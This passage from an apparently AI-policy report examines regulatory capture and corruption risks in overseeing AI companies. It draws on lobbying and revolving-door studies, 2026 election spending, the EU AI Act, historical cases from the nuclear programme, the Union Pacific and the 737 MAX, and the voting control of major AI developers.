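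Nationalising an AI company would also transfer ownership, and would create many of the same opportunities for corruption as privatisation, so the harm done by privatisation is not an argument for nationalisation. Company insiders could bribe officials to pay too much, or officials could threaten to pay too little unless the owners did them favours. If the company were listed, anyone who knew of the plan in advance could trade its shares. None of these studies measures how often this happens. Even Wren-Lewis's data include only three ownership changes that were not from public to private, far too few to support a conclusion.

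AI companies would be unusually hard to price. An old power station has a record of sales and costs, but much of an AI company's value may lie in unreleased systems that its own managers know most about. The government could start from the share price of a listed company, but for an unlisted one it would have to rely heavily on estimates from insiders, or from advisers who might hope to work for the company later.

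The same applies when a government sells a stake in an AI company. Reinsberg and colleagues note that sales open to international bidders may be less prone to corruption than other methods. But national security rules would probably exclude most foreign bidders for an AI company, and the few domestic buyers large enough to take part might already have close ties to the government. This would make independent valuations, published terms and an audit by the legislature more important. Setting up an independent regulator before the sale would also help, since a new owner with political friends will have good reason to oppose one afterwards.

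A government that buys a stake in an emergency and sells it a few years later takes these risks twice. One that trades small stakes in several companies takes them with each purchase and sale, even if it never controls any of them. A government that expects it may have to take over an AI company could agree on a valuation method with the company now, before either side knows who would gain from it.

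## Testing whether companies have captured their regulators

In Wren-Lewis's study of electricity distributors, an independent regulator seemed to limit the effects of corruption at least as well as a private owner did. But a regulator can protect the public from a company only if the company does not control it. Critics often say that AI companies have captured their regulators or soon will. Carpenter and Moss think that scholars and commentators have accepted too many accusations of capture on thin evidence.

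### What someone who alleges capture must show

Carpenter and Moss propose a test with three conditions. Anyone who claims that an industry has captured a regulator should:

1. say what the public interest is in the case at hand, in terms specific enough that somebody could prove them wrong;
2. show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. show that the industry acted deliberately to bring this about, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

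Suppose a law requires an agency to test every powerful AI system, and the agency exempts systems that companies use only internally. Critics could meet the first two conditions by showing that the law was meant to cover such systems. To meet the third, they would need evidence such as a series of drafts showing that the exemption appeared after companies asked for it. If the agency made the exemption because it had too few testers, this would not be capture, even though the public would be just as badly protected.

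The hardest part of testing for capture is defining the public interest. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter suggested looking at the statutes a legislature has passed, so that capture means bending policy away from the purpose of those statutes. This works less well for AI, because few AI statutes exist so far and companies may have influenced them.

A motive is not enough to meet the third condition. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law regulating railroads. He wrote that the commission enforcing it would satisfy the public's demand for supervision and would grow more sympathetic to the railroads as it aged. Scholars have often quoted the letter as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one interested observer expected.

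Stigler worried mainly about industries that obtain regulation to keep out rivals. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive capture", in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. One method is pre-emption, in which a national government overrides the rules of its states. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal regulators stopped states from applying their mortgage laws to national banks and federal savings institutions. Whether to pre-empt state laws is now a central dispute in American AI policy.

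### Why lobbying totals fail the test

A lobbying total shows that an industry tried to influence policy, but not whether it succeeded or whether the public lost anything by it. A country with more lobbying can even have the stricter law. For example, AI companies might spend $50 million fighting a safety bill in one country, where it passes unchanged, and nothing in another, where ministers never propose a bill because they are afraid of losing investment.

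Figures on companies' access to officials also do not show what the officials decided as a result. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and that industry hired 85% of those working on it in 2023. In the same year, 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission, the EU's executive, were with industry. Officials clearly heard from companies far more than from anyone else.

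### Staff who move between government and industry

Many lobbyists used to work in government, and clients may hire them for what they know or for whom they know. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separates the two by examining what happens to lobbyists' revenue when a US senator they once worked for leaves office. These lobbyists lose a contact in power but know as much as before, so if their revenue suddenly falls, clients were probably paying for the contact.

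Blanes i Vidal and colleagues used the reports that lobbying firms had to file every six months between 1998 and 2008. In simplified form, they estimated:

log of revenue = lobbyist's usual level + β × (former employers still in office) + effect of the period

The first term allows for lasting differences in ability. The last term differs by party and by chamber of Congress, so a lobbyist who loses a Democratic senator is compared with others who worked for Democratic senators. The coefficient β then measures the value of the connection.

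Revenue fell immediately by 24% when the senator left, or about $182,000 a year for a typical lobbyist of this kind, and did not recover. The loss was substantial when the senator had served on the committees for finance or appropriations, which control taxes and spending. Clients therefore pay for access to powerful politicians. The study does not address whether they get better laws for their money.

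Patent decisions provide a better test of capture, because each one has a known official and a known result. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) links over a million US patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms, mostly law firms, that later hired some of those examiners. The patent office assigns applications within each technical unit roughly at random, so an examiner can't easily choose a favoured firm's strong applications.

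Patent examiners who later left to work for a firm had granted it 12.6% to 17.6% more patents. They were also more generous to other firms in the same postal area, where they might have hoped to work, and the effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring. The patents they granted to their future employers were also of lower quality, with later patents citing them 21% to 27% less often.

This evidence meets the first two conditions fairly well, since the public has an interest in patents going only to inventions that deserve them. The third is less certain. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that their results do not imply explicit agreements, and an examiner might favour a firm without being asked. By Carpenter and Moss's definition, that would not be capture. This seems a weakness of the definition, because the public gets worse patents either way.

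Other agencies may not follow the same pattern. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite research that found no sign of capture among bank examiners. They also cite a study of lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which found that firms defending companies against the commission hired its harsher lawyers, perhaps because toughness is a sign of skill. *The good and bad of the revolving door depend on context* (2025), a review of the research on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, also concludes that the effects vary between agencies.

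An AI regulator might resemble the patent office, since its staff could probably earn much more at the companies they inspect. Banning staff from taking those jobs would remove the temptation, but Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that such bans can discourage talented people from joining an agency.

### Expert interviews on AI policy

Wei and colleagues conducted an early study of how AI companies influence American policy. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with experts from government, universities and civil society, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each expert a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most.

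| Channel | Interviews | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings and events |
| Academic capture | 10 | Shaping research through money and computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts or releasing only favourable ones |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Benefiting from officials' respect for technical experts and famous executives |
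| Media capture | 7 | Influencing the press, which influences officials |

Experts in only four interviews identified donations and gifts as an important channel of influence. Several of the more common channels would barely show up in spending records. For example, one expert complained that AI companies had focused debate on the text and images their systems produce, drawing attention away from police and military uses.

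The interviews also show how difficult the first condition is to meet. The experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation, including innovation, privacy and preventing harm. A weak safety law could look like a success to someone who cares most about innovation and like capture to someone who cares most about preventing harm.

Most of the experts did not think that companies had captured American AI policy, though many worried about the industry's influence. They mainly feared corrosive capture, meaning weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of these said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars. These are opinions from early 2024, before the industry had spent heavily on elections, and 17 interviews are too few to measure how common any channel of influence is.

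### Counting capture in the news

A more recent study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), sounds much more alarming. The researchers drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture, looked for them in 100 news articles, and found 249 instances in 89 of the articles.

These numbers depend heavily on which articles the researchers chose and what they counted. Of the 100 articles, 25 came from a collection that experts on the subject had shared with one another, and 75 were Reuters stories about AI regulation published around major events, such as international AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the experts' articles and 3% of the Reuters stories. The way the articles were selected, rather than the actual amount of lobbying, can explain this gap.

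Many of the 27 mechanisms, such as exaggerating what AI can do and complaining in public about unfair rules, would not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's test. Disregarding existing laws made up 17% of the instances, and misinterpreting them another 14%. A company that breaks copyright law has not captured anyone unless it also persuades the authorities not to punish it.

The mechanisms were also hard to recognise. Two researchers read each of the 100 articles separately. They initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles, and for 35 they had none in common. They settled their differences by discussion, but this does not show that another pair of readers would have reached the same answers.

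Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, and that their results cannot link the mechanisms of capture to regulatory outcomes. One of the researchers repeats in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* that they cannot draw a causal relationship. Yet the paper concludes that its findings show "the breadth and depth of regulatory capture". Researchers can use a news sample to identify which tactics journalists have reported and which arguments tend to accompany them, such as the claim that regulation stifles innovation, but not to measure what share of AI policy companies control. The sample will also miss whatever companies do in private.

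### Election spending in 2026

In the American midterm elections of November 2026, two rival networks of super PACs campaigned over AI. A super PAC is a political group that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main known donors | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman; investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic |
| Money raised | $125 million | $80 million, half of it from Anthropic |
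| Position | One federal framework instead of state laws | More government oversight of AI |

The amounts come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI developers, executives and investors had given such groups over $180 million by late September. OpenAI and Anthropic both say the networks are independent of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026).

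The total depends heavily on who counts as part of the AI industry. Elon Musk, who also owns an AI developer, spent roughly $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, as Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. Including that money would more than double the total, but Musk has many other interests, and we can't tell how much of his spending concerned AI.

Most of the networks' spending went into the primaries, in which parties choose their candidates. Sledge analysed federal election records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), and Bot Mutiny summarises the results in *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written an AI regulation bill and was running for Congress. Only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending went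 to closely contested races in the general election.

Bores lost in June, after Think Big, the Democratic arm of Leading the Future, had spent over $8 million against him. The $21.3 million includes money spent in his favour, so these figures don't show that the industry bought his defeat. If the two figures cover the same kind of spending, about $13 million came from other sources, and his supporters may have outspent Think Big.

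The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports that most of Leading the Future's candidates in competitive races lost in November, but dozens of others it supported won. Most of its money had gone to candidates who already looked likely to win, so their victories are poor evidence that the money worked, though the winners may still feel grateful for it.

The advertisements also make it hard to treat these elections as votes on AI policy. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) found AI-funded advertisements praising a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA" (Donald Trump's political movement) and a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". The Nation's *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Super PACs Are Spending in Lockstep Against Progressives* points out that such advertisements usually leave out the issue the donors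 care about. A voter could choose one of these candidates without learning that AI companies' backers wanted him in Congress.

### New York's law and the threat of pre-emption

New York, Bores's home state, passed an AI law despite opposition from part of the industry. According to the Los Angeles Times, OpenAI thinks only the federal government should regulate AI, while Anthropic supports state laws such as those of New York and California. As a rough measure of the public interest, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) cites a Gallup poll in which 80% of American adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly.

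By that measure, New York's policy moved towards the public interest, so the law fails the second condition and is not a case of capture. Companies may have softened some of its provisions. To call that weak capture, someone would have to compare the drafts and find out who asked for the changes.

Gold reports that Leading the Future began advertising against Bores in December 2025. The campaign may have been a warning to other legislators. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, accuses Leading the Future of trying to intimidate lawmakers out of regulating AI. Carpenter and Moss accept that threats can produce capture. To show that this campaign did, we would need to find legislators who dropped or weakened AI bills because of what happened to Bores. At least one candidate, Manny Rutinel, was not deterred. He had championed state AI laws in Colorado's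 legislature, made this work central to his campaign, and won a seat in Congress in November.

A federal law that overrides state rules would be a better case for the test. President Trump has already signed an executive order against state regulation of AI, and Leading the Future wants Congress to set a single national framework. The public would lose little if Congress replaced New York's law with equally strong national rules. But if Congress replaced it with almost nothing, after its members had received this much help from the industry, the first two conditions would be easy to meet. The third would still require evidence that the industry's efforts changed enough votes to affect the outcome.

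### The European AI Act

One aim of the EU's AI Act is to ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, which provides the kind of measure Carpenter recommends. While officials were negotiating the Act, companies fought its rules on general-purpose models. Wei and colleagues heard of efforts to widen an exemption for open-source models and to raise the amount of computing power above which a model counts as advanced. They also describe how Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, lobbied for a provision that would have exempted Mistral, a French AI company in which he had an interest.

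The Act nevertheless passed with duties for general-purpose models, so the companies did not get everything they wanted, but they had more success afterwards. They helped draft the code of practice that was meant to explain how developers could meet these duties. Birhane and colleagues cite critics who say that each draft was weaker than the last, until protections for human rights became optional. The Commission also took up the industry's call to "simplify" the Act before all of it applied.

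The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment to the EU AI Act, in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It also banned apps that create fake nude images of people, so it did not weaken every part of the Act.

Compared with the original Act, the delay moved policy away from protecting the public and towards what companies had asked for. But European governments also feared falling behind the United States and China, and might have postponed the duties without any lobbying. Internal records of what officials planned before the companies approached them would help to show whether lobbying caused the delay.

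Statutes are also an awkward measure of the public interest here, because the amendment is itself a statute. Carpenter and Moss think weaker rules are less likely to result from capture when elected legislators approve them than when a regulator acts alone. On present evidence, the delay is a plausible but unproven case of weak capture.

### Expertise and disagreement among companies

Some contact between companies and regulators is necessary. Developers know things about their systems that nobody else does, and a regulator who refused to meet them would write worse rules. *Regulatory capture and quality* goes further, using a formal model to argue that it is not always best to make officials completely immune to influence. In the model, an industry can sway an official partly by producing information that also improves policy, and it would have less reason to produce that information if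 nothing could sway the official.

Officials who rely on companies for information are relying on an interested party, as *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) observes. One former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing where a cryptocurrency exchange had sent former senior officials to speak. The speakers mixed useful knowledge with points that suited the company, and a legislator without technical staff would have struggled to tell the two apart. Wei and colleagues recommend building expertise within government and civil society so that officials can check what companies tell them.

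Another argument against fears of capture is that the industry's interests are divided. Public First and Leading the Future spent millions opposing each other, and officials can learn from one developer what another would prefer to hide. In Laffont and Tirole's account of capture, well-meaning politicians lack this second source of information. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that in recent decades technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. It also expects many other groups to put pressure on an AI regulator, including doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies whose work AI threatens.

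Competition between companies offers less protection on matters where they agree. Rivals might all want to keep their safety problems secret, for example, or limit their liability for accidents. A company that supports regulation may also benefit from it. The same staffer suggested that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, which would cost them little and their competitors more.

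### When there is no separate overseer

Most of this evidence concerns companies, partly because they have outside overseers to influence. A company that wants to release an AI system after it fails a required safety test must persuade a regulator or get the law changed. Its efforts may leave traces in meeting registers, lobbying reports and election filings, which journalists and researchers can search.

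In a national AI project, the minister in charge might be able to waive the test. The public would lose the test's protection, but researchers would find no capture, because no company would have lobbied anyone and the third condition could not be met. A government project can therefore appear free of capture simply because it has no separate overseer.

Even a weakly captured regulator, one that gives in to AI companies on some points, may protect people better than a ministry that checks its own work. A government could give its project an outside overseer with the power to stop it, but the project's leaders and suppliers would then have a reason to capture that overseer.

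## Checking the findings against earlier transformative technologies

The American nuclear programme largely checked its own work for much of its history, so we can use it to test the worry about government projects that lack a separate overseer. We compare it with two private projects: the Union Pacific railway, which investors built with public subsidies, and Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to approve. For each, we ask who could profit, who could inspect the project, who could stop it, and how the wrongdoing came to light.

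Three chosen cases cannot show how often any kind of owner goes wrong. These are well known because they went badly, and similar projects that went well attract fewer inquiries. Even the official auditors who criticised the FAA over the 737 MAX began by noting the agency's excellent safety record. But the cases can show how oversight fails, and whether it fails in the ways the theories and statistics predict.

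### Nuclear technology under public ownership

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The US Army ran it, and private firms and universities did much of the work under contract. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* puts the project's peak workforce at about 130,000, but only a handful of people in government knew its purpose. According to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*, the leaders of the House and Senate hid the funding inside larger spending bills and told other members that it was for the war effort and could not be questioned.

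As a senator, Harry Truman led a committee that investigated war spending, and he wanted to visit the project's plant at Pasco, Washington. The War Department refused, and its head, Henry Stimson, persuaded Truman to drop his inquiry. Truman later became vice president, but according to OSTI's *Harry Truman*, an Energy Department history, he learned what the project was only after President Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945. He received a full briefing on 25 April, little more than three months before the bombing of Hiroshima.

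A memo by Robert Patterson (1945), the under secretary of war, described growing impatience in Congress over the Manhattan Project's size and cost, and rumours of "great waste" and expensive housing. Hardly any legislators could check those rumours, so if historians found no record of large-scale theft from the project, that would be weak evidence that none took place.

The wartime secrecy had an obvious military purpose, but secrecy became harder to defend after a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over on 1 January 1947. The commission inherited the records of experiments in which doctors had injected patients with plutonium. *The AEC's Reaction*, by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, describes how a medical official recommended declassifying a report on two of these patients because it contained nothing that the secrecy rules protected. A declassification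 officer overruled him, fearing a "devastating lawsuit" and the publicity that would follow. Deseret News' *Fear of Suits, Bad Publicity Fueled Secrecy* (1994) quotes another memo from 1947, with orders to classify documents on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits".

In the same year, the commission's general manager set new rules for such research. Doctors had to have some hope of helping the patient and obtain informed consent in writing. None of the 17 earlier plutonium injections met these conditions. The commission would declassify only experiments that met them, so a rule meant to protect patients became a reason to keep the injections secret. A fuller report on the injections, which became the basis for widespread plutonium safety procedures, was not available to the public until 1971.

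The advisory committee found in *National Security and Governmental Prestige* that after about 1950 agencies very rarely classified the existence of radiation research on people. But it also found outright denials that the commission experimented on humans, and a cover story that officials used to collect the bones of stillborn infants. The Los Angeles Times (1995) adds that agencies broke the rules in force at the time, and that full details of 250 deliberate releases of radiation in New Mexico came out only in 1994.

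The officials in these accounts were protecting their agency from lawsuits and a loss of public support, not enriching themselves. It is debatable whether that is "private gain", and no count of bribes or thefts would include it. But the commission had a conflict of interest, since it ran such research itself and also decided what the public could learn about it.

The commission soon had a similar conflict over nuclear power. A 1954 law allowed companies to build reactors and made the commission responsible for both promoting the new industry and regulating its safety. An official who drew attention to a hazard made it harder for the agency to promote the industry. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and divided its work. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission began regulating civilian reactors, while research and weapons went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

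The split gave reactor safety to an agency that did not also have to promote reactors, but it left the old files with the government bodies that had reasons to keep them closed. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Final Report*, President Clinton set up the advisory committee in 1994 to investigate experiments and releases between 1944 and 1974. The American Institute of Physics reported that the committee, almost half a century after the injections, recommended compensation for people whose participation the government had tried to conceal to avoid liability or embarrassment.

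### The Union Pacific and its builders

In the 1860s Congress chartered the Union Pacific to build part of the first railway across the United States. It gave the company land and lent it government bonds as it completed each stretch of track. Because this might not be enough, Congress also let the company borrow from private lenders, who would have a claim on the railway ahead of the government's if it failed.

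The company's main shareholders used this arrangement to pay themselves through large-scale tunnelling. They gained control of a construction firm, Crédit Mobilier, and had the railway hire it at a high price. Suppose a mile of track cost $50,000 to build and the firm charged $80,000. The railway would borrow the extra $30,000, and the firm would distribute it to its shareholders. The added debt would make the government's loan riskier, which would harm taxpayers.

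The House of Representatives' *Credit Mobilier Investigation*, the 1873 report of a committee led by Luke Poland, describes the largest contract. In August 1867 the railway agreed to pay $47 million for 667 miles, or about $70,000 a mile. The contractor, Oakes Ames, was also a member of Congress. He passed the contract to trustees, who were to divide the profits among Crédit Mobilier's shareholders.

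The insiders' profit is hard to estimate because they took much of their payment in stocks and bonds of uncertain value. The Spatial History Project's *Railroaded* reports that the firm's bookkeepers put the cost of the work at $50.7 million and the profit at $42.8 million, counting the securities at face value. Discounting the securities reduced the profit to $11.9 million. The economic historian Robert Fogel estimated $13 million to $16.5 million, according to notes from Stanford University. Some of the profit was a reward for risk, since the Poland committee accepted that most investors had been unwilling to invest in the railway. But the insiders had set the price on both sides of the contract, so there was no market test of how large that reward needed to be.

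Ames worried that Congress might investigate or regulate the railway. From December 1867 he offered members shares in Crédit Mobilier at their face value of $100, when the owners thought them worth at least double. He wrote to a colleague that "we want more friends in this Congress", and explained that men need no persuading to look after their own property. He wanted members to resist hostile laws, such as a bill to regulate the railway's rates, rather than pass new ones.

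Some members paid nothing for their shares. Ames agreed to sell ten shares to James Garfield, a future president, for $1,000 plus $47 in interest, and let the dividends cover the price. The bonds from an 80% dividend sold for $776, and a 60% cash dividend added $600. Together they covered the $1,047, and Garfield received a cheque for the remaining $329. HistoryNet recounts that he swore he had never owned or agreed to take any of the stock. The committee found that he had agreed to take it and had understood what the cheque was for.

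Crédit Mobilier set aside only 343 shares for Ames to distribute. If the shares were worth two to four times face value, the total discount was between about $34,000 and $103,000, at most 0.2% of the $47 million contract. By comparison, bribes in the OECD's foreign bribery cases averaged 10.9% of the transaction. Influence may have been cheap because Ames chose members who already favoured the railway and asked them only to stay alert.

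The president appointed some of the railway's directors to protect the public's interest, and the law barred them from owning the railway's shares. One of them, James Brooks, was also a congressman. He had already secured 100 Crédit Mobilier shares when he obtained 50 more for $5,000, at a time when those 50 were worth $15,000 to $20,000, and put them in his son-in-law's name. The committee found that he let the Ames contract go ahead without opposing it.

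The scheme came to light because its members quarrelled. Henry McComb, a shareholder who believed the firm owed him stock, sued in 1868, and his evidence included Ames's letters. The *New York Sun* published the story on 4 September 1872, almost five years after Ames began selling the shares (Mitchell, *Ultimate Congressional Scandal*).

The Poland committee recommended expelling Ames and Brooks but cleared the other sitting members it examined of any corrupt motive. The House only censured the two men, according to the encyclopedia article *Crédit Mobilier of America*. American Heritage's *It Was Bad Last Time Too* calls the investigation a whitewash. That may be too harsh, because the committee published damaging evidence about several members, but it was still judging its own colleagues. The government also sued the Union Pacific, but the Supreme Court ruled that it could not sue until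 the railroad's loan fell due in 1895.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

A regulator that lacks enough experts may ask the companies it regulates to do some of its checking. The FAA has done this for more than 50 years. It authorises certain Boeing employees to act on its behalf, for example by confirming that a design meets its rules, while Boeing continues to pay them. According to *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, the FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers and Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers.

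Two nearly new 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The main inquiry is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. Both aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The software relied on a single external sensor. In both crashes that sensor gave false readings, and the software kept forcing the nose down.

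Boeing had strong commercial reasons not to draw attention to MCAS. It was racing its European rival Airbus and wanted to spare airlines the cost of training pilots in simulators. In 2013 its staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more checks and training. A Boeing employee acting for the FAA agreed to the plan.

Boeing also knew from a 2012 simulator test that one of its pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, a delay he considered catastrophic. Official guidance assumes that pilots will react within four seconds. Four Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. Often no rule required them to pass on such information. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had felt undue pressure.

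The committee's staff called the result regulatory capture, but some of it was closer to deception. In March 2016, Boeing managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS. Within hours, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not learn about the redesign until after the first crash. A regulator can make a bad decision because a company withheld information, without having come to serve that company.

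Other evidence fits Carpenter and Moss's test better. FAA managers overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing over the protection of the MAX's rudder cables and over lightning protection on the 787. The specialists had identified a risk to the public, and FAA officials testified that Boeing had pressed for the decisions. But neither decision caused the crashes. The Senate Commerce Committee, under a Republican chairman, reported that Boeing improperly influenced pilot tests while the FAA was reviewing the grounded MAX, so criticism of the relationship did not come from only one party.

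Penalties had not made much difference. In 2015 Boeing paid $12 million to settle a series of FAA investigations, and would owe up to $24 million more if it broke the agreement. Its gross profits over the period when most of the violations occurred were more than $80 billion. Konisky and Teodoro argue that regulation of public utilities is weak partly because fines don't hurt them, and fines evidently didn't hurt Boeing, a very large private company, either.

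The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, following China, the EU and Canada. Foreign regulators mattered because they could ban the aircraft from their own airspace whatever the FAA decided. At the end of 2020 Congress passed a law that, among other things, requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about their designs. A few months later, the Department of Transportation OIG's audit *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* still found it unclear whether the FAA could spot the next serious risk at Boeing.

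The FAA also stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX in 2019, and for each new 787 in 2022. According to View from the Wing, officials tried to return this power in 2023 without objective criteria, and gave up after a panel blew out of a MAX in flight in January 2024. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) announced in July that it had found comparable quality in both sets of weeks over eight months, and gave the task back to Boeing.

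Having the FAA and Boeing alternate weeks is a better test than most regulators attempt, though Boeing's staff presumably knew which weeks were the FAA's. But the test covered only final certificates, which confirm that a finished aircraft matches its approved design. The fault in MCAS before the crashes was in the design itself, and Boeing employees continued to check designs on the FAA's behalf throughout.

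### When the overseer wants the project to succeed

| | Nuclear programme | Union Pacific | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could profit? | Officials who avoided lawsuits and kept public support | Shareholders of both companies, and legislators with cheap shares | Boeing's shareholders, and managers it rewarded for meeting deadlines |
| Who could look inside? | A few officials and congressional leaders | Government directors, one of whom held shares | The FAA, partly through staff whom Boeing paid |
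| Who could stop it? | The president, or Congress if it had known enough | Congress | The FAA and foreign regulators |
| How did it come to light? | An official inquiry decades later | A lawsuit between insiders, then a newspaper | Two crashes, then documents and whistleblowers |

Ownership seems to have affected what people gained from abusing their position more than whether they abused it. The railway's owners took money, while the nuclear officials protected a programme and its reputation. This difference fits Martimort and Straub's theory.

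Under all three arrangements, some of the people responsible for checking the project had a reason to want it to go ahead. Formal separation did not always prevent this. Brooks was a government director but shared in the profits, and Boeing's certification unit officially represents the FAA but Boeing pays its wages. Asking who pays an AI inspector, who can dismiss him, and what he loses if he says no would be more informative than asking whether he is formally separate from the project.

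The railway also raises a difficulty for Bostrom's proposal. He sees an advantage in wide share ownership because powerful people, including political representatives, would have a personal interest in protecting an AI company's property from seizure. Ames sold shares to congressmen for much the same reason. An important difference is that Ames sold them secretly and below value, whereas Bostrom has an open market in mind. But a legislator who paid full price would still lose money if he voted for a safety rule that reduced the company's profits. The House of Representatives committee thought that members should not buy shares in a company that depended on Congress, even if they only wanted a good investment. An AI company could sell shares widely and still exclude the people who write and enforce the rules that govern it.

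Routine oversight exposed none of these abuses in time. This is partly because the cases were chosen from scandals, and problems that inspectors catch early seldom become famous. But Dyck and colleagues also found that auditors and analysts normally miss most corporate fraud. In the nuclear case, secrecy probably lengthened the delay, because the people who might have sued or complained lacked the documents, and some did not know what doctors had done to them.

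### Where advanced AI differs

Aircraft crashes are impossible to hide, and regulators knew from the MAX crashes which aircraft to ground. Some AI failures might be as visible, but if officials used a system to spy on their opponents, the victims might never find out, as with the plutonium injections. Regulators were too late in learning from the first MAX crash, and a government could not count on learning from a first AI accident, because the damage could be irreversible.

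Outsiders have one advantage with AI that they lacked with the Manhattan Project, which is that anyone can test the systems companies sell to the public. But they can't test a model that a company or ministry uses only internally, and such a model may be more dangerous than the ones on sale.

The biggest difference between AI and these earlier technologies may be the number of people a project needs. Most of the Manhattan Project's 130,000 workers did not know what they were building, so the size of the workforce did not prevent secrecy. But that many workers needed housing, wages and supplies, and rumours about the project reached Congress. McComb's lawsuit and the Boeing whistleblowers likewise depended on insiders who had a grievance or a moral objection. If AI systems did most of the research, a project might need far fewer people, which would leave fewer who could refuse an order or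 tell an outsider.

A small group might also need less help to use the technology it had built. Ames had to keep Congress friendly because Congress could regulate his railway. Bostrom warns that AGI could automate intelligence analysis, propaganda, policing and military work, and so make coups easier. People who controlled such a system might not need legislators to tolerate them.

Advanced AI still requires large data centres and a great deal of electricity, which are difficult to conceal. Outsiders could learn from them that a project exists, but not what its leaders are doing with it. Truman's committee knew about the plant at Pasco but could not tell from that what the plant was for. Inspectors of an AI project would need access to its systems and staff as well as its buildings.

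## Assessing the companies that build advanced AI

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic gave outside researchers unusual access to its internal data and staff, but kept the right to redact parts of what they published. Outsiders mostly learn what an AI company's leaders choose to show them, so it matters who those leaders are and who can replace them.

### Votes and the power to dismiss

Shareholders normally elect a company's directors, who appoint and dismiss the chief executive. Each ordinary share carries one vote. At the five companies below, special shares give control to people or bodies that own less than half of the business.

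| Company | Who controls the votes | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Separate body with a mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Elon Musk | In effect, only Musk | None |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | A board that Zuckerberg can elect | None |
| Alphabet, which owns Google | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | A board that the two can elect | None |
| OpenAI | A foundation, for the election of directors | A board that the foundation appoints | The foundation |
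| Anthropic | Seven founders on most matters, a trust for most board seats | A board on which the trust elects the majority | The trust |

Musk's position is the most secure. SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026 and listed its shares in June. Insiders hold Class B shares with ten votes each, and Axios' *Musk declares himself CEO for life* (2026) puts Musk's share of the votes at 85%. Fortune (2026) describes an investors' letter that puts it at 79%, with 42% of the equity. Only Class B holders can remove him as chief executive or chairman, and he holds most of the Class B shares.

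He could keep control with a much smaller stake. At ten votes a share, an owner needs only about 9% of the shares to match everyone else's votes. The investors' association CII (2026) objected to a further rule, under which Class B holders elect 51% of the directors as long as any Class B share exists.

Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta, according to the brokerage Webull, and Page and Brin have kept just over half at Alphabet. All three hold shares that carry ten votes each. Zuckerberg is also Meta's chief executive, whereas Page and Brin have given that job to someone else, whom they could dismiss.

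### OpenAI's foundation

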